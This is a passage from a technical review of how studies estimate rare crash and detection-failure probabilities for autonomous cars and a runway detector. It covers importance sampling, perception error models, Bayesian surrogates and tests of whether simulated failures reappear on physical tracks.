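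Each run also drew new values for 404 weights in the network that drove the other cars, which changed their driving style. O'Kelly and colleagues count about 500 varied parameters, including the starting conditions. All five cars shared the same weights within a run, so the base distribution could not directly represent one reckless driver among four careful ones.

The danger score was the shortest time to collision during the run. At any moment, this time is the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car 10 metres away and closing at 5 metres per second is 2 seconds from a collision. Even a crash scored above zero, because O'Kelly and colleagues measured the distance from the centre of the test car to the edge of the other vehicle, and the simulator stopped as soon as two cars touched. In their sample videos, two runs scored 0.23 seconds but only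 one of them ended in a crash, and a third run crashed with a score of 0.56 seconds.

The reported probabilities are therefore the chances of a score falling below a threshold, not of a crash. The lowest scores also included many sideswipes, because a car's sides are closer to its centre than its bumpers are. Someone worried about a detector missing the car ahead would care more about front-end collisions.

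The study tested two driving systems, neither of them a commercial product. The first was an imitation-learning network that received distances and closing speeds from 20 simulated lidar beams. The second used a publicly available network to steer from rendered camera images, but took its throttle commands from the lidar network. An error in the camera network could therefore steer the car into another vehicle, but missing a vehicle in the image could not prevent the car from slowing down.

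The experiments did not vary the weather, the lighting or the quality of the sensor data. They therefore tested whether the method works on a system that contains learned perception, but provided little evidence about how often perception causes a crash.

### Gains and costs of importance sampling

In runs sampled from the learned proposal, other cars boxed in the test car, the cars behind it drove 20% faster, and the other drivers changed lanes and braked hard more often. Across the experiments, the proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as naive sampling. The table gives the lidar driver's results as events per million runs, with standard errors. The naive estimate from 1.3 million runs serves as the ground truth.

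| Shortest time to collision below | Naive, 1.3 million runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs | Naive, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 seconds | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
| 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 seconds | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

At 0.15 seconds, importance sampling had less than half the standard error of naive sampling with the same number of runs. Naive sampling would have needed about 4.4 times as many runs to match it. At 0.20 seconds, importance sampling gave no gain.

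Besides these 100,000 runs, O'Kelly and colleagues used 500,000 to learn the proposal (100 rounds of 5,000), for a total of 600,000. Naive sampling with 600,000 runs would have been more precise at all four thresholds. Its standard error would have been about 4.6 per million instead of 8.9 at 0.14 seconds, and about 47 instead of 95 at 0.19 seconds. For this driver, learning the proposal was worthwhile only if the testers went on to use it for many more runs.

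The method did better on the camera driver, where simulations ran about 15 times slower. O'Kelly and colleagues used only 20,000 runs for learning and kept the settings they had tuned on the lidar driver. At the lowest threshold, naive sampling would need between four and five times as many runs as importance sampling to be equally precise, even with the learning runs included in importance sampling's total. This assumes that importance sampling's standard error can be trusted.

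O'Kelly and colleagues also report a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over driving on real roads. A factor of up to 30 comes from running the simulator faster than real time, which helps naive sampling just as much.

### Why the estimates may be too low

For the lidar driver at 0.19 seconds, importance sampling gave 1,080 events per million and the large naive run gave 1,330, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap this large a little over 1% of the time in a single comparison, but up to 5% of the time in at least one of the table's four comparisons. At 0.14 seconds, importance sampling gave the higher estimate.

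The shortfall is more consistent in the camera driver's results, which are again given per million runs. Both methods had about 50,000 runs, and there was no larger run to compare against.

| Shortest time to collision below | Naive | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 seconds | 113 ± 46 | 59 ± 18 |
| 0.23 seconds | 206 ± 62 | 130 ± 29 |
| 0.24 seconds | 432 ± 90 | 190 ± 31 |
| 0.25 seconds | 675 ± 113 | 452 ± 135 |

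Importance sampling gave estimates lower than the naive ones at every threshold, by between a third and a little over a half. The four rows are not independent, because a run that counts at 0.22 seconds also counts at the other three thresholds. The naive estimates are also uncertain, and the first is based on only about six events. Still, the largest gap is again about 2.5 standard errors. Chance could plausibly explain the shortfall for one driver, but less plausibly for both.

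A missed failure mode would produce this pattern. O'Kelly and colleagues limited the shift in the average of each of the 404 weights to 0.01 for numerical stability, and allowed only one peak in the distribution of each starting condition. A proposal that makes the cars behind faster will seldom generate scenes where the test car runs into a slow car ahead. If such scenes made up a fifth of the events at 0.19 seconds and the proposal almost never drew them, the estimate would be too low by about the observed amount.

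The estimates could also be low even if no failure mode was missing, because the permitted proposals allowed very large weights on rare runs. Near the end of a starting range, the base density falls in proportion to the distance from that end, while the proposal's density could fall as fast as the sixth power of that distance. A failure there would have an enormous weight and almost no chance of being sampled.

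The large naive run could help settle the question, since it contains about 1,700 events at 0.19 seconds. Testers could calculate how likely each event was under the learned proposal. If about a fifth were extremely unlikely and shared a cause, the proposal had missed a failure mode. O'Kelly and colleagues don't report such a check.

A version of the cross-entropy method went wrong in this way in a later experiment by Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), reported in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. They tested it on a simulated pendulum that a controller keeps upright against random pushes. The pendulum can fall to either side, but the method learned to produce falls on only one, and its estimates of the probability of a fall were 54% too low on average. The estimates varied by only about 5 percentage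 points over ten repetitions, so repeating the experiment would not have exposed the error.

In another test by Delecki and colleagues, where a car approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk, the same method's estimate was 22% too low. They suspect that the proposal distribution was too spread out. Either explanation could therefore account for a shortfall of around 20%, like the lidar driver's.

### How rare the simulated events were

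The rarest event O'Kelly and colleagues estimated occurred in about 12 of every million simulated runs. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, or about 1.35 per 100 million stretches of 2 km. The simulated event was therefore roughly 900 times as common as a death over 2 km of human driving.

It was also a much less serious event, because a score below 0.14 seconds means a sideswipe or a very near miss, and most of those are not fatal. To compare the simulated driver with people, testers would need to know what share of these events are fatal and how the simulated driver performs on other roads and in other traffic.

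Estimating a probability of 1.35 in 100 million with a 10% error would take about 7.4 billion naive runs. Reducing that number 20-fold would still leave 370 million. The reduction may be larger for rarer events, since the method's advantage grew as O'Kelly and colleagues lowered the threshold. However, a missed failure mode would also be harder to notice for such events.

### Replacing the detector with a model of its errors

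A detector trained on photographs may miss a car in a rendered scene that it would find on a real road, or the reverse, so tests on rendered images can mismeasure perception failures. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, avoided rendered images by using a perception error model, a statistical substitute for the detector that needs little compute. The model takes a description of an object, such as its distance and how much of it is hidden, and returns the probability that the real detector would find it. Piazzoni and colleagues had used a simpler version when they deleted objects from Apollo's view at random.

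The detector was YOLOv3, a public network, which Innes and Ramamoorthy used in a version trained on the KITTI collection of street photographs. They matched each labelled obstacle in the photographs to the closest box the detector had drawn, and recorded whether the detector had found it. They also described each obstacle with 14 numbers for its type, position, orientation and how much of it was hidden. This gave them 37,498 examples. They then trained a small network to predict the detector's success from the 14 numbers, by minimizing

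−Σ [*y* log *m* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *m*)].

Here *y* is 1 if the detector found the obstacle and 0 if it missed it, and *m* is the model's predicted chance of detection. When the detector misses an obstacle, a more overconfident prediction adds more to the total. A predicted chance of 99% adds 4.6, and one of 90% adds 2.3.

The fitted model did somewhat better than a model that gave every obstacle the same chance of detection. Its average loss on held-out examples was 0.226, compared with 0.260. For a pair of obstacles, one that the detector found and one that it missed, the fitted model rated the found one as easier to detect about 78% of the time. The 14 numbers evidently left out much of what made the detector miss obstacles.

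Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the model can't produce false alarms, because it starts from a list of real obstacles. They also acknowledge that it doesn't account for weather, time of day or reflections from the road, since the KITTI labels don't record them. They don't say whether YOLOv3 was trained on the photographs they used to measure its errors. If it was, the model's miss rates are probably too low for new scenes.

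In the braking test, run in the CARLA simulator, one car follows another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind, until the leading car stops abruptly. The follower applies its emergency brakes if the detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres, and the run counts as a crash if the gap falls below 2 metres. The only random element is whether the detector detects the leading car, which the error model samples at each of 100 time steps, 0.05 seconds apart.

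### Sampling long runs of misses

A crash in this test requires many misses in a row, so ordinary simulation almost never produces one. Innes and Ramamoorthy ran 10,000 naive simulations and saw no crashes. Importance sampling can make misses more common, but if it does so at every step, most of the added misses occur when they don't matter. They therefore used a second network as the proposal distribution, which set the probability of a miss based on the current distance between the cars.

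The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. If the error model gives a 1% chance of a miss at some step and the proposal gives 50%, each miss there multiplies the weight by 0.02. Seven such misses multiply it by about 10⁻¹². Differences this large can stall the learning because one or two runs outweigh all the others. Innes and Ramamoorthy raised each weight to the power 0.1 while fitting the proposal, which reduces a ratio of 10²⁰ between two weights to 100. They used the original weights for the final estimate.

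After ten rounds of 100 simulations, the detector was nearly perfect at long range under the proposal distribution, but it missed more often as the cars got close enough for a delay in braking to cause a crash. About half of the final 100 runs ended in a crash. Over ten repetitions of the whole procedure, the estimated crash probability averaged 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

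The estimate is rough, but naive sampling would need about 340 trillion runs to match its precision. The ten repetitions used around 12,000 runs in total, including those that set up the initial proposal. In theory, the method reduced the number of runs by a factor of nearly 30 billion.

Innes and Ramamoorthy could not check their estimate against the true failure probability, because no one could run enough simulations to obtain it. They relied on two indirect signs, the share of runs that crashed and how probable those crashes were under the error model. They also repeated the experiment with two other ways of scoring how close a run came to a crash, which gave estimates of 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵. The results agree fairly well, but all three versions used the same error model and the same kind of proposal, so the same flaw could affect all three.

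In one of their comparisons, a crude proposal that gave the detector a 50% chance of a miss at every step produced crashes in 77 of 100 runs. Its estimate was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸, with a standard error of only 18%. With 1,000 runs, the estimate rose by a factor of 18,000 but was still about 10²⁹ times lower than the adaptive one. Someone looking only at the share of crashes and the standard error would have preferred the crude proposal.

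The error model has a more serious weakness than the sampler. It treats misses in different frames as independent given the obstacle's 14 numbers, so a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. Salay and colleagues warned against this assumption. It is also why the estimate is so small, since seven independent misses at 1% each have a probability of 10⁻¹⁴.

If one leading car in a million had a shape or paint finish that the detector never recognised, the crash probability would be at least 1 in a million, or 200 million times the estimate. The KITTI photographs might contain no such car, in which case the fitted model would look just as good. Running more simulations would not correct the estimate. Testers could instead let the chance of a miss depend on what the detector did in earlier frames, but to fit that model they would need labelled video that includes unusual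 vehicles.

The figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is therefore best read as the crash risk from unlucky runs of independent misses alone. It is so small that almost any other cause of a crash would outweigh it.

### A runway detector for a cargo aircraft

The system closest to a real product in these studies was a prototype from Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. It uses a neural network to detect the runway in images from a forward-facing camera during the approach to landing. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) estimated how often the network would fail to detect a runway. Two of the four researchers worked for Xwing, which also funded the study.

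Moss and colleagues varied only the aircraft's distance from the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, and the angle of its approach, from 1 to 7 degrees. For each pair of values, the flight simulator X-Plane rendered the view from the aircraft, and the detector either found the runway or missed it. The base distribution gave higher probability to angles near 3 degrees and to short distances, where detection matters most.

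Running the detector on every possible view would be slow, so Moss and colleagues built a faster surrogate model to predict the results for untested views. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which bases each prediction on the results from tested views and gives more weight to nearby ones. Its uncertainty grows with distance from the tested views. A final step converts its output to a failure probability between 0 and 1.

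In each round, the program chose three new views to test.

1. The first was where the surrogate was most uncertain, with a preference for likely conditions.
2. The second was near the predicted boundary between success and failure, where the failure probability is one half.
3. The third was a random draw from the region where the surrogate predicted failure.

Choosing the most uncertain points protects against missing a failure region. On an artificial problem with two separate failure regions and a limit of 90 tests, choosing only points near the boundary gave an average error of 94%, because the program kept refining one region. Using all three kinds of point reduced the error to 3.6%, and choosing only the most uncertain points reduced it to 4.4%.

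After 333 rounds, Moss and colleagues used the surrogate to classify every point *x* on a grid of 500 distances by 500 angles. The estimated failure probability was the share of the base distribution that fell on predicted failures,

*P* ≈ Σ *p*(*x*) *g*(*x*) / Σ *p*(*x*),

where *g*(*x*) is 1 if the surrogate predicts a miss and 0 otherwise. This step required no more images.

The detector missed the runway in 571 of the 999 views tested, and the estimated failure probability was 0.0058, or about 1 in 170. At that rate, random sampling would have produced about six misses in the same number of views. The surrogate showed several separate regions of failure, which helps engineers decide what to fix.

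Moss and colleagues had no true failure probability to compare with this estimate. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's error was below 1% after 999 tests, but those problems also had only two variables. They could have checked the runway detector's estimate directly. If the true probability is near 0.0058, about 17,000 random views would measure it with a relative error of about 10%, far fewer than the 1.3 million simulated drives in O'Kelly and colleagues' reference run.

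Adding variables would make the method much harder to use. A grid with 500 values for each of five variables has about 31 trillion points, and the time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests. Moss and colleagues suggest adding the aircraft's roll angle, the weather, the time of day and different runways. Until someone adds them, the estimate describes only the conditions they simulated, and a detector that fails when the sun is low could have the same estimate as one that doesn't.

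The figure is also a rate per view, not per landing, and the study doesn't estimate how long misses last.

Moss and colleagues write that Xwing was using this work to supplement its certification process with the US Federal Aviation Administration, alongside the conventional procedure for aviation software. They stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed base distribution, and recommend learning it from recorded flights. They also propose test-flying a safe subset of the simulated views and comparing the results.

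### Methods tested against known failure rates

Other studies have used simpler systems that run fast enough to measure the failure probability directly. In 2020, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, introduced a method that moves from ordinary runs to failures through a series of intermediate distributions. Each one multiplies the base probability of a run by

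e^(−*β* × distance from failure),

where the distance is zero for a run that fails. At *β* = 0 this is the base distribution, and as *β* grows, safe runs become less and less likely. The program estimates how much of the total probability survives each increase in *β* and multiplies the results together, with a final correction for the safe runs that remain. This resembles multilevel splitting, but it penalises safe runs gradually where splitting discards them. A neural network also reshapes the space of scenarios at each stage, so that successive distributions overlap more and the program can move around within them more easily.

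Two of the systems tested were neural networks that play a car-racing game from the pixels on the screen. Their average scores were almost identical, 903 and 899, but one failed (scored below 150) on about 25 tracks in a million and the other on about 9.5 in a million.

Naive sampling with the same budget had a typical error of about 100% for both networks. The new method's errors were about 48% and 35%, which is still large. The reference figures came from 2 million naive runs each, which produced only about 50 failures of one network and 19 of the other, so these figures were themselves uncertain by roughly 14% and 23%.

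Sinha and colleagues also tested a controller that drives a car out of a valley in a standard benchmark. Other researchers had formally verified that it would reach a required score from every starting position in a given range if the car began at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover. In 50 million naive runs, the controller missed the required score about 16 times per million. Multilevel splitting did worse than naive sampling on this problem because the failures lay in a thin, irregular region that it explored poorly.

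Delecki and colleagues used a proposal that depends on the current state, as Innes and Ramamoorthy had done for long runs of misses. O'Kelly and colleagues had fixed all the disturbances in their proposal before a run began. A state-dependent proposal chooses each disturbance during the run, so it can push a pendulum in whichever direction it is already leaning, and a single rule covers both failure modes.

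They tested it on four simulated systems and used 10 million naive runs of each as the ground truth. The table shows the average error over ten trials of 50,000 runs.

| System | Failures per million runs | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | −54% | −4% |
| Car approaching a crosswalk | 59 | −22% | −2% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 22 | −18% | −5% |
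| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 66 | +63% | +6% |

The final estimate reuses the runs from the learning stage, so the total is 50,000 runs. Naive sampling with that many runs would produce between one and three failures per trial. The improvement over the cross-entropy method on the pendulum is large and has a clear explanation. The remaining errors of a few per cent are too small to interpret, because the ground truth is estimated from 200 to 660 failures and is itself uncertain by 4% to 7%. Individual trials were less accurate than these averages, with a typical error of 18% for aircraft collision avoidance.

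None of the four systems was a commercial product or contained a perception network. The crosswalk test came closest to testing perception, since its disturbances included errors in the pedestrian's perceived position and speed. The aircraft test assumed perfect perception.

### Guaranteed bounds when the search misses failures

A learned map of the failure region can miss some failures, so testers may want a bound on the failure rate that holds even then. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* derives such a bound and tests it on two simulated controllers, neither of which uses learned perception. Both tests estimate how often the system fails from starting conditions that a simplified model had classified as safe.

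In the first test, the simplified model assumed that a car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car could brake at only 3, so it hit the vehicle ahead in 0.845% of the supposedly safe starting conditions. In the second test, a small four-rotor aircraft had to stay between two heights. A Gaussian process learned a map of where the aircraft failed, but the map missed some failures.

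The bound remained valid because 85% of the test runs came from the base distribution, which also covers the failures outside the map. After a million runs, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure probability, compared with 1.43% from naive sampling. The true value, estimated from 100 million naive runs, was about 1.37%. The difference between the two bounds would hardly affect a decision about whether to fly.

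The formula also shows how hard it is to guarantee a bound on a much rarer failure. For *N* runs, the bound is the importance-sampling estimate plus an allowance that depends on the observed variance, plus a fixed term of

7 ln(2/*b*) *w* / (3(*N* − 1)),

where *b* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong and *w* is the largest possible weight. With 95% confidence and 85% of runs from the base distribution, this term is about 10/*N*. Even if the tests produce no failures at all, the bound can't go below it. The rule of three gives 3/*N* for the same number of naive runs without a failure. So this method can give a tighter guarantee than naive sampling when failures are common enough to appear in the tests, but not when they are so rare that naive sampling would find none.

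### Checking estimates of rarer failures

Sinha and colleagues ran 50 million naive simulations for their faster systems, enough to measure a failure probability of about 2 in a million directly with a 10% error. The death rate per 2 km of human driving is about 150 times lower, so an estimate at that level has to rely on evidence that the method was accurate for more common failures.

That evidence is weaker if rare failures differ in kind from common ones. In O'Kelly and colleagues' study, the lowest time-to-collision scores came disproportionately from sideswipes, so a method's good performance at a higher threshold may reflect a different mix of crashes.

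Testers can sometimes make failures more common by using a worse version of the same system. Innes and Ramamoorthy describe a method that starts with versions of a network saved early in training and uses their failures to guide the search in the finished version. Testers could also check the sampler on the early versions, which may fail often enough for their failures to be counted directly. But Innes and Ramamoorthy point out that the method assumes the finished system fails in similar ways. If further training removed the common failures and left a rare one that the early versions seldom revealed, a sampler could pass the check and still miss that failure.

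## Whether failures found in simulation occur on tracks and roads

A sampling method can agree with millions of naive runs and still be wrong about the road, because both use the same simulator. Engineers call the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in the world the simulation gap. The most direct way to measure it is to run the same test in both places.

### How a simulator can misrepresent what a car sees

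A camera simulator draws each frame from a three-dimensional model of the scene. A frame can look right to a person but differ from a photograph in its noise, its reflections or the texture of a coat, and a detector trained on photographs may depend on any of these. A lidar simulator calculates where each laser pulse lands and how much light comes back, so a simulated pedestrian may return more or fewer points than a real one. Simulating weather requires another model. Delecki and colleagues limited the problem by adding simulated rain to real lidar recordings, but how realistic their failures are still depends on how realistic that rain is.

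The gap between simulation and reality can produce failures that would never happen on a road, which waste engineers' time. It can also hide real failures, which is more dangerous because nobody investigates a scenario that passed.

Comparing average accuracy doesn't reveal either problem. Suppose testers rebuild a recorded drive in a simulator and run the same detector on the real and the rendered frames. It misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in each, but only 10 are missed in both. The miss rates are identical, yet the simulator has reproduced only 10 of the 50 real misses and added 40 that didn't occur in the real frames. A useful comparison therefore has to match individual objects, and preferably the length of each run of misses too.

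### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, took scenarios from a simulator to a physical track, GoMentum Station in Concord, California. The simulator contained a detailed copy of the track built from lidar scans and photographs. They used a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, whose neural networks detected obstacles from a real lidar.

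Fremont and colleagues simulated a scenario in which a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then continues. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far she walked before hesitating, and how long she hesitated. The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's. They drew 1,294 combinations of these values at random, and the car broke this requirement in about 2% of the simulations. They then chose seven combinations to test on a track, where a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road, and ran each two to five times.

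| Result in simulation | Test cases | Track runs | Track runs that broke the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, with settings close to a failing case | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, with settings far from the failing cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The track therefore reproduced 5 of 8 simulated failures (62.5%) and 14 of 15 simulated passes (93.3%). If the simulator's results were unrelated to the track results, the chance of at least five of the six track violations falling in the eight runs with simulated failures would be under 1%. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests because those eight runs repeated only two test cases.

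One of the five reproduced failures was a collision. The car braked, crept forward several times while the dummy hesitated, and then hit it. Replaying the car's data showed that Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least one second. Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the other violations to planning, usually because the car switched between yielding and overtaking. They attributed one other to a prediction that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

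A reproduced failure may not have the same cause as the simulated one. The match depends only on the distance between car and pedestrian. Four track runs of the same test case produced one perception failure, one planning failure and two safe passes. An engineer who fixed the fault found in simulation might therefore leave the cause of the collision unfixed.

The car also behaved less consistently on the track than in simulation. In one test case, the closest distance was 4.78 metres in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. Only one test case passed in simulation and failed on the track, with a closest distance of 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres on the track.

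Some of this variation came from the test equipment. For example, an operator had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To remove that effect, Fremont and colleagues measured what the dummy did in four track runs and simulated each run five times with those values. At the worst moment, the simulated and real paths still differed by about 5 to 11 on a measure that combines metres and seconds. Repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by about 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. Fremont and colleagues also list rendered images, the lower density of simulated lidar points and differences in computer hardware as possible causes, but their experiment can't separate these. They conclude that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the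 real car.

### Failures that the simulator misses

The table makes the simulator look better at predicting passes than failures. For estimating risk, though, the passes are the bigger worry, because there are so many more of them. If *s* is the share of scenarios that fail in simulation, the real failure probability is

*P* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*,

where *a* is the share of simulated failures that are real and *b* is the share of simulated passes that fail in reality.

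In the track study, *s* was 2% and *a* was about 62.5%, so simulated failures would contribute about 1.25 percentage points to *P*. If *b* were only 1.3%, scenarios that passed in simulation would contribute just as much, so they would account for half of all real failures. The observed failure rate among simulated passes was 1 in 15, but that overstates *b* because most of those runs deliberately used settings close to failing ones. The five runs with settings far from any failure were all safe, but so few runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

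Showing with 95% confidence that *b* is below 1.3% would take about 230 track runs without a failure. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day to do about 25 runs, so 230 runs would take them roughly nine such days for one kind of crossing.

For rare failures, this requirement becomes impractical. If the simulator gives a failure probability of 1 in a million, *b* must be well below 1 in a million for the estimate to be roughly right. By the rule of three, showing even that *b* is no higher than 1 in a million would take 3 million physical tests without a failure, and testers use simulation to avoid testing on that scale.

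Testers can reduce the amount of track testing needed to check a simulator by comparing more than passes and failures. Each track run also gives distances, braking times and thousands of detections, and differences between simulation and track in these measurements show up long before a crash does. However, this checks the simulator in ordinary conditions, so it may miss a detector's rare blind spots.

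Track tests can also leave out whole groups of failures. Fremont and colleagues found a second group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian started late, but did not test it on the track because those cases were harder to stage with the equipment.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues report far larger savings from importance sampling than the studies described so far. They trained simulated traffic to endanger a car, then used that traffic to test a real car on two tracks.

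Training such traffic is hard because almost nothing that happens on a road affects whether there will be a crash. In one of their experiments, the program controlled the eight vehicles nearest the test car and chose one of 33 manoeuvres for each ten times a second. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the program after every choice, even those made when no vehicle was close enough to matter. Most of these adjustments are noise, which makes it hard for the program to learn from the few that are informative.

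Dense reinforcement learning drops the moments that don't matter and joins the remaining ones together, so that the result of a run passes back only through the choices that could have influenced it. Dropping these moments doesn't change the average adjustment. Let π(*a*|*s*) be the probability of choosing manoeuvre *a* in situation *s*. If every manoeuvre leads to the same expected result *v*, the average adjustment from that situation is

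Σ π(*a*|*s*) × *v* × ∇π(*a*|*s*)/π(*a*|*s*) = *v* × ∇Σ π(*a*|*s*) = 0,

with both sums over all manoeuvres *a*. It is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their total can't change (∇ stands for the change in a quantity as the program's parameters change). In the eight-vehicle experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The program then learned to cause crashes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning with the same settings made no progress.

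In practice, the program has to estimate which moments matter. Feng and colleagues used a formula that approximates the chance of a crash within about the next second.

To estimate crash rates, they used the formula to select the most dangerous nearby vehicle and its most dangerous manoeuvre, and used the network only to set the probability of that manoeuvre. All other behaviour follows models fitted to recordings of human drivers. Importance-sampling weights correct for the extra danger, so the estimated crash rate stays unbiased.

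However, Feng and colleagues found that training could make the estimates too low. A run without a crash earned zero reward, and a run with a crash earned a penalty, which was larger for crashes with large weights. A program that learned only from its own traffic could therefore improve its score by avoiding crashes that were hard to estimate, and in their test such a program underestimated the crash rate. They solved the problem by collecting the training data from separate, unchanging traffic that made the dangerous manoeuvre with a probability of 1%.

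The corrected method agreed with naive sampling on a simulated two-lane highway, within the precision of the tests. The reference figure came from 234 million naive runs with only about 37 crashes, so a shortfall of 20% could have gone unnoticed. Natural traffic produced a crash in about 1 of every 6.3 million stretches of 400 metres, compared with about 1 in 310 for the trained traffic before weighting. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, naive sampling needed 190 million runs and the new method needed about 91,000, a 2,100-fold reduction. These totals leave out the driving used to train the traffic, but the same traffic also worked for a second driving model without retraining.

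The method still depends on its formula for danger. An earlier version used a stand-in model of the tested car to find dangerous situations. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, which Feng co-wrote, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) warn that if the real car is unsafe in situations where the stand-in is safe, the traffic will rarely create those situations, and the estimated crash rate may be too low. They propose combining several stand-ins and adjusting the mixture as results come in.

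The 2023 method could have the same weakness for perception failures. If a detector can't detect a certain kind of trailer, a formula based on positions and speeds would still rate a slow approach to that trailer as safe, so the traffic would create the situation no more often than naive sampling does.

### Virtual cars on a real track

For the physical tests, Feng and colleagues ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a Lincoln MKZ. The car drove around a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and an urban course at Mcity, both in Michigan. The other vehicles were virtual. A simulator tracked the car's position and moved them in response, so collisions with them caused no damage.

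The estimates reached the 30% precision target after about 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 at Mcity. Feng and colleagues estimate that this would take 25 million and 21 million tests in natural traffic, or roughly 160,000 and 180,000 times as many. They did not drive the 25 million highway tests, which would have covered about 100 million kilometres. They base their claim of testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster on these comparisons and the simulation results.

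The larger factor applies to simplified traffic. Feng and colleagues expected to need about 10,000 laps with the full models of human driving, too many for an academic group, so on the tracks they replaced those models with randomised versions of two standard traffic formulas. The result shows that a real car can complete this kind of test in a practical number of runs, but 156 laps may not be enough in realistic traffic.

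The tests also did not cover the car's ability to detect other vehicles. According to the paper, the simulation sent information about the surrounding vehicles directly to the car by radio. The researchers also drew virtual vehicles into the front camera's images, with optional rain, snow or fog, but they do not describe using these images to drive the car. The car located itself with a high-precision satellite receiver and a detailed map. In the notation of Piazzoni and colleagues, the tests measured the driving policy's response to the true scene *W*, with the perception error *E* close to zero.

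Michigan Engineering (2023), the university's own account, says the method makes testing much cheaper because test vehicles meet more rare events in less time. That is a fair description when the events are dangerous manoeuvres by other drivers. The smaller track study is more informative about pedestrians the detector misses, because its car had to detect a physical dummy with its own lidar.

### Recorded drives, generated scenes and known crashes

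Building simulated sensor data from recordings can make it more realistic. Some simulators reconstruct a recorded street and redraw it from new positions, so the test car can leave the path the recording car took. Generative world models use a neural network trained on driving video to produce scenes that nobody recorded.

Both can make a scene look more like the camera's usual input, but they have to fill in whatever the recordings lack. If the training video contains hardly any people pushing bicycles at night, the network has few examples from which to generate one. It may generate an easier version that the detector recognises, and the tester would record a pass.

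*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) describes a virtual copy of roads and traffic that updates from live vehicle and roadside sensor data and stores the riskiest scenes for further tests. One of its five scenario types is a blocked sensor. However, the evaluation compares driving programs in simulation, and these programs receive the distance and relative speed of the car ahead as numbers, so it can't show whether a detector would miss the same objects in simulation as on the street. Liu acknowledges that the framework's practical value depends on how well results transfer from simulation to reality.

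Testers can also start from real crashes. In 2021, Scanlon and colleagues published Waymo's simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes. Replaying a crash with new software in place of one of the drivers shows whether the software would repeat that driver's mistake, and the situation is plausible because it happened.

A collection of past crashes is a sample of human failures. People crash because they are drunk, tired, distracted or speeding, so software that is none of these should avoid many such crashes. Its own failures may happen in scenes that people handle easily, which leave no crash record to replay. A car that avoided every crash in the collection but caused as many new ones by hitting pedestrians with unusual shapes would be no safer overall.

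Crash records seldom contain the sensor data a self-driving car would have received. Testers have to simulate those data or assume that the car detected everything, so the gap between simulated and real perception remains. They also have to decide how the other driver would have reacted when the software drove differently from the person it replaced.

### Crashes that the tested car did not cause

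In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue that many test methods are ineffective, invalid or both. They call a method effective if it finds failures quickly, comprehensively and with few resources, and valid if its results reflect what it is meant to measure. Their main objection about validity is that searches often create situations that no car could handle, and the resulting crashes are counted as software failures. They collected several published analyses of who was to blame.

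| Test method | Simulated accidents | Share not attributable to the tested car |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 100% |
| AV-Fuzzer (other vehicles react to the tested car) | 192 | 78.6% |
| DriveFuzz (other vehicles follow set paths) | 31 | 32.3% |
| Carla Leaderboard (a public benchmark) | 104 | 24.0% |
| Other vehicles trained by reinforcement learning | 256 to 290 | 5.9% to 36.7% |

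Some searches also find the same failure repeatedly. A tool called DoppelTest produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but Li and colleagues report that only four were distinct. The others differed in objects that should not have affected the car's driving. The number of failures a search finds is therefore a poor measure of how many faults the software has.

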